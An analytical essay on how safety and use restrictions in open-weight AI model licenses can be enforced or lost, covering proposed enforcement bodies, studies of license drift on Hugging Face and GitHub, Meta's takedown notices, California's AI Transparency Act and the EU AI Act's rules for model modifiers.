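In *Leveraging IP for AI governance*, a paper in *Science*, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner propose a shared enforcement body for AI licenses. The proposal combines copyleft with the methods of patent trolls, companies that buy patents to sue people, according to the summary *How to troll for good*. Schmit and Wagner explain the idea in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). Developers would release models and datasets under licenses with ethical conditions, then pool their enforcement powers in a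 "troll for good" that could fine violators, publish guidance and recall harmful models.

The proposal, called CAITE (Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement), leaves open who would run the enforcement body and where it would be based. A private body couldn't fine someone who had never agreed to its rules, so it might need help from a legislature. The Undark article doesn't discuss what happens when a developer sells its business.

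A shared enforcer would be more like the holder of a conservation easement if it owned rights in the model and used Qt's sale terms. This arrangement is an extrapolation from these precedents, and no developer appears to have adopted it.

A would transfer all its rights in the weights to an independent charity, the holder. The holder would license them back so that A could run the model and sell access to it, but only on safety terms. For example, A couldn't do weapons work or publish a new version without first giving the holder its test results. The Free Software Foundation's license back to contributors would be a poor model for this license, because it lets them do whatever they like with their own work.

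The holder could impose duties to act as well as prohibitions, since A would agree to them directly. It would still have to word them carefully. Under the rule in *MDY*, the case about game bots, publishing an untested version could be copyright infringement, while running the model for weapons research might only be a breach of contract.

A might prefer to transfer less. The Copyright Act lets an owner transfer any part of an exclusive right separately, so A could give the holder only the exclusive right to copy and distribute the model for military customers. E could not then buy that right from A, because A would no longer have it. This arrangement is more like an easement, because A keeps the rest of its rights. However, the narrower transfer would not cover dangers that A failed to foresee.

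A could also keep all the rights and promise the holder a veto over certain uses. This would be the easiest version to set up but also the weakest, because E would not be bound unless it made the same promise. If A went bankrupt, a US court might also let it abandon the agreement and leave the holder with a claim for money.

| What A gives the holder | Limit on E if E signs nothing | What the holder can do |
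|---|---|---|
| Nothing; A only publishes a license | E must respect existing permissions | Nothing |
| A contractual veto | None from the contract itself | Sue A for breach |
| The exclusive right to supply military customers | E lacks that right | Sue E if it supplies them |
| All rights in the weights | E needs permission to copy them | Sue E if it copies them |

The last two rows assume that copyright protects weights. Even if it does, A must sign a written transfer, and the holder should record it at the Copyright Office within a month if A signs in the United States. Otherwise A could sell the same rights to E, and E could win if it paid in good faith, didn't know about the holder and recorded its purchase first. Recording a transfer counts as notice to everyone only if the Office has also registered the work. If it refuses to register weights, the holder will have to make sure likely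 buyers learn of the transfer some other way.

### Who could sue, and what E would get

Because the holder would own exclusive rights, it wouldn't depend on A or E to act. It could sue E for copying the weights without permission and, at least in theory, D as well. But A would have to give up real control. Law360 notes that courts examine the whole contract when deciding whether the new owner of a patent may sue. If A could veto the holder's lawsuits or take the rights back at will, a judge might decide that the holder was an owner in name only. A could also name a backup enforcer, as landowners can in an easement.

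A's license from the holder should not pass to E unless E signs the same terms. If E refuses, it can still buy A's computers and hire A's staff, but it will not have permission to copy the weights onto its own machines. The holder could also require thirty days' notice of any sale, as the FTC did with N-Data. It could keep A liable if E fails to meet its obligations, as the Qt agreement does with earlier owners.

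If E buys A's shares, A remains bound by its license. E might then try to move the weights to another company in its group. In that situation, the Qt agreement requires an affiliate that receives the copyrights to join the agreement too.

A's motive for agreeing to any of this is less clear. In return for their commitments, National got its technology into a standard, and Trolltech gained the confidence of developers who were building on Qt. A would be giving up control of what may be its most valuable asset, and lenders and investors would take that into account. A might still agree in order to win customers or partners who didn't trust an ordinary promise. It would have to act early, because once E has offered a high price for unrestricted weights, A has a strong reason not to restrict them.

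### How the arrangement could fail

If weights carry no copyright, the contract would still bind A, but E could use the weights without the holder's permission unless it had signed too. The holder would need to ask a court to stop the sale before it closed, since A might afterward be an empty company. If E bought the weights knowing about the contract, the holder might sue it for interfering with that contract. Trade secrecy could give the holder a stronger right over unreleased weights, but publishing them would end that protection. A could transfer things it more clearly owns, such as its training code or the model's name, but E could rewrite the code and choose another name.

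E could also train a new model instead of using the old weights. A company with A's data, computers and researchers may be able to make one that does the same work, whereas a rancher can't escape an easement by making another ranch. The holder's rights in the old weights would not cover the new model, because it isn't a copy.

The Qt agreement deals with a similar problem by covering future releases automatically. If the owner replaces part of Qt with something substantially equivalent, the replacement counts as part of Qt. The holder could likewise require A and E to apply the safety terms to any later model they trained on the same data or on the old model's outputs. This would bind only companies that had signed, and the obligation would attach to the company rather than to particular weights. But without such a clause, the restriction might soon cover only a model that nobody wanted,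 because developers replace their models so often.

Finally, the holder might agree to weaker terms. The KDE Free Qt Foundation has accepted changes, some in exchange for something valuable. KDE (2016) explains that Qt's owner agreed to release its commercial add-ons as free software, while the Foundation allowed new add-ons to use the GPL alone. Companies making closed software would then have to pay for the new add-ons. Changes to the required licenses need three of the four votes on the Foundation's board. KDE and Qt Group each appoint two members, so neither can approve a change without a vote from the other side.

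The IEEE was less careful with National's promise. In 2002 Vertical, which owned the patents before N-Data, offered to license them on reasonable terms but dropped the $1,000 price. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008), the IEEE's patent administrator asked for other changes to the offer but did not object to dropping the price, and the IEEE posted the new letter on its website. The FTC later enforced the original promise. Had it not, manufacturers might have lost the benefit of the promise because the IEEE, which had received it, did not defend it.

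A holder needs some power to revise outdated terms, but it could be required to publish proposed changes and get the backup enforcer's consent. The FSFE's safeguard would need adjusting, because if the rights returned to A whenever the holder betrayed its purpose, A would benefit from persuading the holder to betray it. The rights should pass to another charity instead.

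## What happens to license terms once models are copied and modified

In the running example, C stripped A's license from a model and republished the model under a permissive one. Researchers have counted how often people do something similar on Hugging Face and GitHub. They find that license terms often disappear, although some of the counts depend on a debatable reading of the licenses. None of the studies covers what people do with the models afterward.

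### How common use restrictions became

Uploaders choose the license label that Hugging Face shows for each model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted these labels on 174,163 licensed models in January 2024. RAIL licenses had grown from almost nothing to the second most common type in about sixteen months, behind only Apache. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on 1.7 million models, of which nearly 650,000 had a license.

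| Date | Models with a RAIL license | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 2025 paper describes this as growing adoption. The number of these models did nearly double after January 2024, but their share halved because other models multiplied faster. The size of the fall is uncertain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of licenses written specially for machine learning at 19 percent in April 2025. The two teams probably classified licenses such as Llama's differently.

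The early growth of RAIL licenses is also weaker evidence of what developers wanted than it seems. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL license because Stable Diffusion had one. Anyone who published a modified Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so one popular release could produce thousands of restricted models whose makers had never chosen the terms. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads.

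Some developers did choose use restrictions deliberately. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers for their 2024 paper, and all four wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it. The team also ran a website that assembles a license from a menu of clauses, and people used it to make 308 licenses in fourteen months. They often picked clauses against disinformation but seldom picked those on warfare, injury or death, so A's ban on weapons work would have been an unusual choice. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm.

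### Fine-tuned models often carry a different license

Many models on Hugging Face name the model they came from, which lets researchers draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this for 1.86 million models. It compared license labels in 320,065 pairs of a model and one derived directly from it. The labels differed in 14.98 percent of pairs, or about 48,000.

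The license changes mostly went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licenses so that as many changes as possible ran from a license earlier in the order to a later one. In the best order, 84 percent of the changes did. Google's old Gemma license came first, followed by two versions of the Llama license and two RAIL licenses for image generators. When a Gemma derivative's license label changed, the new label was most often Apache or MIT, both permissive licenses.

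Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* required anyone distributing a derivative to put the use restrictions in their own agreement, supply a copy of Google's terms, and include a short notice file. Someone who changed the license label to Apache might still have included all of these somewhere in the files. But anyone who read only the label, as D might, would conclude that there were no use restrictions.

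A changed label is not always a violation. The Apache license lets people release their own modifications on stricter terms, and some seem to have done so, because the general OpenRAIL label comes after both MIT and Apache in the study's best order. Most derivatives (85 percent) kept their parent's label. The study doesn't give a separate figure for use-restricted models, which is the figure A would most want.

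Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. Carelessness and software defaults could also explain much of the drift in license terms. Models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent in their labels and other recorded traits. Shared habits or tools would produce that pattern, but random mistakes would not.

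Safety information gets lost along with the license. A model card is the page where a developer describes a model, its risks and its intended uses. On average, a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If A explained its restrictions on its model card, D might never see the explanation, even if B and C both acted in good faith.

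### Applications built on models

Jewitt and colleagues also traced licenses from models into the software that uses them. They took 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than twenty "likes" and searched GitHub for Python code containing the models' names. They then analyzed the code to check that it ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 repositories, the folders that hold a project's files.

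The team could classify both licenses for 362,424 links between a model and a repository, and found a conflict in 128,568 of them (35.5 percent). In 84.9 percent of these conflicts, the model had a machine learning license, usually with use restrictions, and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of links from models with machine learning licenses led to a repository that also had a machine learning license, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licenses.

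The 35.5 percent figure depends on how one reads the licenses. Jewitt and colleagues treat machine learning licenses as requiring every application to include the model's original terms. But many of these applications probably contain no copy of the model, just a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. Publishing that line does not distribute the weights, and the permissive license covers the programmer's own code. Meta now requires its agreement to accompany only products that "contain" Llama, so a programmer who used Llama this way would have a good defense.

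Two other compatibility checks, both designed for ordinary software, found conflicts at only 1.1 and 3.2 percent of the same links. Jewitt and colleagues object that these methods ignore use restrictions. The objection is fair, but it also means that most of their result depends on how they interpret one group of licenses. Without the most common type of conflict, their conflict rate would fall to about 5 percent.

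Another finding supports the more cautious reading. Among repositories that call closed commercial AI services, 81.5 percent also have permissive licenses. Those programmers were licensing their own code, not trying to relicense a company's private model, and many people who used Llama may have been doing the same.

The study is more convincing as evidence about notice. Someone who downloads one of these applications will usually find a permissive license and no mention of the restrictions on the model it runs. Jewitt and colleagues also built a tool that suggests compatible licenses, and it found at least one for 86.4 percent of the conflicts. Most of the programmers could therefore have chosen a compatible license. This suggests that the conflicts arose more from ignorance or indifference than from terms that nobody could follow.

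### Many models never had a license file

A pass-on clause works only if there is a license document to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked for this document, but only in models, datasets and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licenses are permissive, but they still require people who redistribute the material to keep the license text and copyright notice.

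Of 4,077 models with a license label, 95.8 percent lacked the full text of the license. Only 3.2 percent had both the text and a notice naming the copyright owner, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven (1.5 percent) had both the text and the notice. One popular model with no license text was used in 907 applications, so their developers could not copy the text from the model.

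Some models are still published without their license files. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, a Hugging Face user called namton1727 pointed out to Google that a repository for its Gemma 4 model had an Apache label but no license file.

The team also traced 2,104 links from the few models with complete paperwork to applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 cases, or 5.75 percent. This low rate probably overstates the problem, since an application that only fetches a model may not be redistributing it. The researchers also searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring only punctuation, spacing and capitals, so they would have missed a paraphrase.

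Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference between models and applications partly to the design of GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub shows a project as a list of files, and programmers expect one of them to be called LICENSE. Hugging Face shows the license as a label taken from the model card, so an uploader can fill in the label and forget the license file. Hugging Face's policy calls for more than a label, but the site does not enforce it.

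The audit did not cover use-restricted licenses, so it is not direct evidence about A's terms, but its results are still discouraging for A. Keeping a copyright notice takes almost no effort and does not limit what anyone may do with a model. If people forget to keep the notice, A can't expect them to take more care over a long list of forbidden uses.

### A lost license is not a misuse

All of these studies examine labels and files, not how people use the models. If C deleted A's license and used the model only to write birthday poems, the statistics would include a violation. They would not include one if someone downloaded the model from A's own page, kept every file and then broke the license by using the model for fraud.

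The figures therefore measure how well license terms, and notice of them, are passed on. They do not show how many people break the restrictions or whether the restrictions reduce harm. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the misuse of similar models under different licenses, but they cannot see most misuse.

McDuff and colleagues (2025) call the tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions "severely lacking". Companies that check compliance with open source licenses scan code automatically, review it by hand, or wait for someone to complain. A scan can find a restricted model inside a product but usually can't determine whether customers are using the product to deceive people. McDuff and colleagues recommend public complaint systems, which would help with visible abuses such as deepfakes but do little about private ones.

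*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, described RAIL licenses as better suited to establishing norms than to binding people. That may be right, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on norms either. Data from Hugging Face would miss some of it, such as when a company's lawyer reads the license and cancels a doubtful project.

### Developers give up the restrictions

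While researchers were documenting how often restrictions got lost, some of the largest developers stopped imposing them. McDuff and colleagues note that DeepSeek released V3 with use restrictions but released the later R1 under the MIT license. Stable Diffusion moved to an open source license and then back to a restricted one. McDuff and colleagues think developers care about misuse but are unsure what effect use restrictions will have, since nobody has standardized the clauses or tested them in court.

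Google followed in April 2026, when its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. People had downloaded earlier versions more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants, all under Google's own terms. Google said it made the change so that developers would have more freedom to build on the models, could run them privately on their own machines, and would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". According to *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*, developers had long complained about the old terms.

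Google treats the restrictions as an inconvenience to customers, which they were, especially for careful companies whose lawyers had to read them. None of the reasons it gives concerns safety, and it doesn't argue that the restrictions had failed or that something else would serve the same purpose.

Earlier in 2026, Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* describes as a turn away from the strategy of publishing weights. In August it returned to publishing weights with Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, presenting American open models as a way to challenge the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, called the new terms "markedly different from Llama", as quoted in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight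 Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026).

Competition is probably the main reason companies drop use restrictions. A developer choosing between two models of similar quality has a reason to prefer the one without a list of forbidden uses, and DeepSeek had already offered a strong model without such a list. A company that keeps its restrictions may lose users to one that drops them, while people who intend to break the restrictions can use either model. NVIDIA and Ai2 have also moved away from use restrictions.

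The change will also make future studies harder to interpret. Someone who republishes Gemma 4 under Apache keeps all of Google's terms, which no longer restrict use. Researchers may soon find fewer violations even if people's use of the models hasn't improved.

### Takedown notices in 2023

Developers have rarely tried to enforce the terms they imposed. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit over a responsible-use term. Developers have instead sent a few letters asking people or websites to remove copies.

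The best documented of these examples concern Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had not released to the general public. On March 20, 2023, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl. Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove the material and take action against the account holder. The notice did not mention a license or any harmful use.

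By then, users had made many copies, or forks, of llama-dl on GitHub. The sender of the notice had looked at a sample and believed that all or most of the forks infringed too. Because there were more than a hundred, GitHub applied the notice to the whole group of 403 repositories. A could hardly have reached so many copies by suing people one at a time. Some of the repositories may have contained nothing of Meta's, however, since nobody had checked them all.

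Hugging Face handled a similar request in public. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member reported that Meta had asked the company to take down a copy of LLaMA, and invited Meta and the uploader to explain themselves on the page "for accountability and transparency". One commenter defended the repository as merely "a dataset dump" and directed readers to another copy on the same site.

These notices work well as long as nobody objects. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if the person who posted the material contests its removal, GitHub restores it after ten to fourteen days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. If Meta had received a counter notice, it would have had to sue to keep LLaMA's weights down, and a judge might then have decided that copyright did not protect them. Losing would have harmed Meta far beyond one repository, because the ruling would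 have encouraged everyone else who had a copy.

A would be in a worse position than Meta, which could at least say that it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA. A has given everyone permission, with conditions. So even if the weights were copyrighted, the rule in *MDY* would probably let A bring a copyright claim against someone who distributed the model without its license, but not against someone who put it to a banned use.

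### Meta's notice of May 2026

In the next well-known case, the Heretic Free Software Project, which had published altered Llama models, announced in May 2026 that it had received a legal notice from a company representing Meta. According to Techyon's summary of the project's statement, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project then removed all its Llama derivatives from every model repository it controlled.

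This is the closest recorded case to a developer successfully enforcing its rights against modified versions of an open-weight model. Meta got what it apparently wanted without going to court, from people openly hostile to it. The statement criticized how Meta had developed Llama.

It is difficult to say which legal right was decisive. AI Productivity, a technology news site, reported that Meta's specific claims had not been fully disclosed. Meta might have relied on copyright, breach of the Llama license, its trademark in the name, or several of these. A volunteer project with little money might also comply with a letter whose legal basis is weak, because fighting a company the size of Meta would ruin the project even if it won.

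The notice got some pages taken down, but the project could delete only what was in its own repositories, and anybody who had already downloaded the models still had them. The notice also gave the project a reason to become harder to reach. The project said it was setting up copies of its software on other services and working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

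### Two disputes over credit

Public criticism can sometimes achieve what a lawsuit would. In 2026 the coding company Cursor faced complaints that it had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi without proper credit, and the Japanese company Rakuten faced similar complaints over a model based on DeepSeek's. Both disputes were about attribution, not dangerous use. Outsiders could pursue them because each company had a public product and a reputation to protect, unlike someone who runs a stolen or relabeled model at home.

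### Tracing a model to its source

Suppose A finds a model on D's website and suspects that it came from A's model. If D has kept the model card, it may name the base model, but only 29.6 percent of the models in the 2026 audit named one, and some of the rest had none to name. Without that record, A needs a technical test.

One method is to plant a fingerprint before release. A trains the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase, and later enters the phrase into D's model to see whether it gives that answer. A doesn't need access to D's files. Unlike the file fingerprint that a registry might use, this kind can survive small changes to the weights. But further training may weaken the response, and A can't prove much in public without revealing the phrase.

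Another method compares the models' weights. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights should not match closely, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. A needs a copy of D's weights to run this test, and can get one only if D has published them or through a court. The test is less reliable for models merged from several others. It also can't detect a distilled model, which may contain none of A's weights.

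A third method is to watermark the model's output. A watermark is a statistical pattern in text or images that a detector can recognize, so A could link a piece of disinformation to its model without knowing who ran it. The *Cheatsheet* reported no known robust watermark for language models as of 2024 and noted limits on those for images. Open weights add a further difficulty because the person running the model also controls the software that would add the watermark.

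McDuff and colleagues describe fingerprints and watermarks as promising, but they give no error rates and write that developers lack viable ways of tracing models. A made-up example shows why the rates matter so much. A has a test that detects 90 percent of its models' derivatives and wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. A runs it on 1.86 million models, of which 100 came from A. The test finds 90 of them but also flags about 1,860 unrelated models, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models came from A.

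The same test is much more useful when A already has a suspect. If D's model has an unexplained resemblance to A's and D can't produce any record of training it, a positive result on top of that is fairly strong evidence. A could also demand a much lower false alarm rate before accusing anyone, but the test would then miss more derivatives of A's model. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag only about two models in the whole collection.

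Even a perfect test would show only where the model came from. That might be enough to enforce a pass-on clause, which is breached by republishing the model without A's terms, but to enforce the weapons ban A must also find out what D did with the model. McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't track misuse may instead try to make their models perform badly at the tasks they want to prevent. The protection would then be in the weights, so C could not remove it by deleting a file but might still remove it by further training.

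### What hosting sites can do

The sites that host models are in a better position than A. They have a copy of each public model, know which account uploaded it, and can remove it quickly. They also do not need to own any right in the weights, because a host can refuse to keep a model that breaks the site's rules without relying on copyright.

Hosts could also prevent some accidental losses of license terms by copying the parent model's license into the new repository when an uploader names the parent, and by asking for an explanation if the uploader changes the license label. GitHub's example suggests that a site's design affects what people do. But this would not catch uploaders who don't name the parent, and C has a reason not to.

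Hosts also have good reasons to be cautious about removing models. If a site removed a model whenever a developer complained, developers could have models taken down without a court's approval, even to suppress criticism or a competitor's product. Hugging Face's decision to ask both sides to comment in public and GitHub's practice of restoring contested material protect users against this. They also slow removal, and most of the damage from a dangerous model may be done in the first few days.

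Removal affects only future downloads. Once D has the file, the model runs on D's computer without contacting Hugging Face, GitHub or A, and nothing in it checks whether D's permission is still valid. Google advertises that people can run Gemma 4 privately, without relying on anyone's servers. Local use is no longer limited to small models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, as one that people can run on Apple desktop computers.

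D can also upload the model again, under another name or on a site in another country. A can send another notice, but people can still get the model from any copy that A fails to find. Removal still limits access when a model is new and few people have it, or when most potential users would not look beyond the main sites.

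## Laws that make an obligation follow the model

D's two good defenses against A's license, that D never agreed to it and that A may own nothing in the weights, don't work against a statute. A legislature can impose a duty on anyone who modifies, hosts or offers a model, whatever license came with the file. It can also strengthen private arrangements, as the Uniform Conservation Easement Act did for land. California first combined the two approaches by requiring developers to put a particular term in their licenses, then changed course in September 2026. The European Union imposes duties directly on whoever counts as a model's provider.

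### The license term that California required

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) is meant to make AI-generated images, video and audio traceable. It originally covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly users. These providers had to add a latent disclosure to the system's output, meaning hidden information that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They also had to offer the public a free tool for detecting it.

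A licensee might remove the feature from such a system, so the act required providers to oblige licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled that ability, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

If A's model generates images and B disables the disclosure, an ordinary license would let A ignore the breach to avoid a dispute. Under SB 942, A had to act, because the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue A for $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. A 30-day delay could cost A $150,000. The same officials could ask a court to order B to stop.

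The act thus turned a promise to A into a duty to the state. B's duty to stop came from the statute, so B could not avoid it by arguing that copyright does not protect weights or that copyright law preempted A's contract. Henderson and Lemley cite the act as an example of lawmakers' optimism about license terms. Their doubts about enforcement apply less to this term than to most, because public officials could enforce the last step without A's help.

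But the process still began with a license. B had accepted A's terms and was clearly a licensee. D knew only of C's permissive license, and A could hardly revoke a permission it had never given D.

SB 942 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a second act, AB 853, postponed it to August 2. Another bill, SB 1000, replaced the licensing rules less than two months later, on September 30. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) had noted in August that the legislature was already considering that bill.

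### Revoking permission to use a file that B already has

Revocation does not disable weights that B has already downloaded. Under SB 942, revocation gave officials grounds to seek an order against B, but they still had to know who B was.

Compulsory revocation also caused trouble for open source developers. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the law. They argued that open source licenses are meant to be permanent and irrevocable, so that people can safely build on each other's work. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that the group had not named any license that the law would thwart. It argued that permissive licenses such as MIT let redistributors add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra term that satisfied California's law.

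The Conservancy had a good legal point, but the extra term would remove much of what attracts people to the MIT license. A company building a product on the model would have to consider that it might lose its permission.

The legislature mostly accommodated the developers. Under the enacted text of SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), A no longer has to put a term in its license or revoke anything. It must tell licensees about their duties under the act. If A knows that an identifiable licensee, B, has modified the system so that it no longer complies, A has 72 hours to either end B's permission or send B a notice. If B gets a notice, it must fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, and must tell A within 96 hours which it did. If B does neither, or doesn't reply, A must report B to the attorney general.

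For open weights, a notice is a better tool than revocation. A can send one even if its license is irrevocable, and B's resulting duty expressly covers copies and modified versions. (Under Meta's Llama agreement, by contrast, B could argue that it may keep its fine-tuned version after losing its license.) Read literally, the statutory duty to stop applies only to a licensee who "receives a notice". If A only revokes B's license, A may have to rely on the license to make B stop, so a careful developer would also send a notice.

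SB 1000 is weaker in other ways. It dropped the provision that let officials seek a court order against a licensee who kept using the system. B can still face a $5,000 penalty, but the rule that counts each day separately does not mention licensees. A also does not have to monitor anyone, and it may prefer not to look for breaches because its duties begin only when it knows about one.

The industry group TechNet wanted lawmakers to make licensees directly responsible instead of leaving developers to police their customers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. SB 1000 may have partly done this by removing the million-user threshold. The act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. B has published a modified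 model, so B may well be a provider with its own duty to add disclosures, whatever A's license says. If courts read the definition that way, this would be the most important change for open weights.

### Sites that offer models for download

AB 853 also covers sites that offer a generative AI system's source code or weights for download. From January 1, 2027, they may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary written before the bill passed, points out that the rule sets no minimum size for a site. It could apply to a university's mirror or a project's own release page as well as to Hugging Face and GitHub.

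This rule could do more about C than the licensing rules can. It applies whether C accepted A's license or deleted it. Once somebody shows Hugging Face that C's version does not add disclosures, the site must stop offering it or risk a penalty.

The definition of a hosting site contains a drafting error, which SB 1000 did not fix. It refers to making weights available for download "by a resident of the state", but the sentence is so garbled that the resident could be the person who downloads the model or the person who uploaded it. If it means the uploader, the definition would exclude most of the world's models.

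It may also be hard to prove that a host knew the disclosure was missing. Separate software sometimes adds the disclosure, so inspecting the weights may not show whether it is missing. A host that never tests its models can usually say that it did not know.

Even if everyone complied, people could strip the disclosure from an image afterward. Screenshot tools, file compression and ordinary editing programs can remove watermarks fairly easily, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The act does not require disclosures in text at all, and it does not affect A's weapons ban. California has attached one modest safety feature to models more firmly than a license could, but it would need further laws to do the same for other features.

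### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, fall on the provider. The provider is roughly the person or company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

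B does not inherit these duties from A but can acquire its own. According to guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

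A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If A trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, it used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold for B is a third of that, or about 8 × 10²⁴. If B then fine-tunes the whole model on 200 million tokens, it uses about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations and would need about 33,000 times as many to reach the threshold.

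If B cannot find out or estimate how much computation A used, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is lower than the ordinary threshold for A's model, but B is still far below it.

The test works poorly for safeguards, which people can remove with very little training, though it makes sense for a company that trains a model until it is effectively a new product. B could strip out A's safeguards and remain thousands of times below the threshold. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that B had significantly changed the systemic risk. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. B would cite that sentence, although the guidelines are not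 binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

If B exceeded the threshold, its documentation would need to cover only the modification and the new training data. But a modified version of a systemic-risk model also counts as a systemic-risk model, so B would have to notify the Commission and take on the testing and security duties as well. The statute can therefore impose the affirmative duties that courts are reluctant to attach to land or goods, though it rarely does. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first.

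The Commission set the threshold where it did partly because an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that A should foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of its safeguards, and take them into account before publishing the weights, while it can still decide not to publish.

| Party | California's act | EU AI Act |
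|---|---|---|
| B, who fine-tunes and republishes | Fix or stop after a notice; may also be a provider | A provider only after a very large modification |
| C, who re-uploads B's version | Fix or stop after a notice, if C is a licensee | Not the model's provider |
| D, who runs it privately | Probably none | Not the model's provider |
| E, who buys A's business | A provider of any public system it produces | The provider of any new model it releases in the EU |
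| The hosting site | From 2027, must not knowingly offer systems without disclosures | Not the provider of models that others upload |

Under both laws, E has duties because of what E does, so nobody has to prove that E inherited a promise from A, as they would under a contract. If D builds the model into a product for European customers, the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply to D.

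The Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall of open weights, like a revoked license, would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

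In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended act still covers model providers wherever they are established, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments also prohibit two more practices, starting December 2.

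### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Open-source providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

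A license qualifies only if it lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines first prohibit restrictions on use, except requirements to give attribution or to distribute later copies under the same or comparable terms. A few paragraphs later, they allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate to the risk and do not unfairly target particular groups. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), in a passage added after the guidelines came out, notes that the Commission's draft did not include this allowance.

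A's ban on weapons work would probably qualify. BigScience's ban on medical advice would be harder to defend as proportionate, because it applies even when a doctor checks the answers. Meta's Llama 4 license should fail regardless of its safety terms, because the guidelines specifically rule out extra licensing requirements for companies above a certain number of users. They also rule out requiring a separate commercial license for particular uses, so if A banned weapons work but sold an arms manufacturer an exemption, the Commission could reasonably treat the ban as a sales policy.

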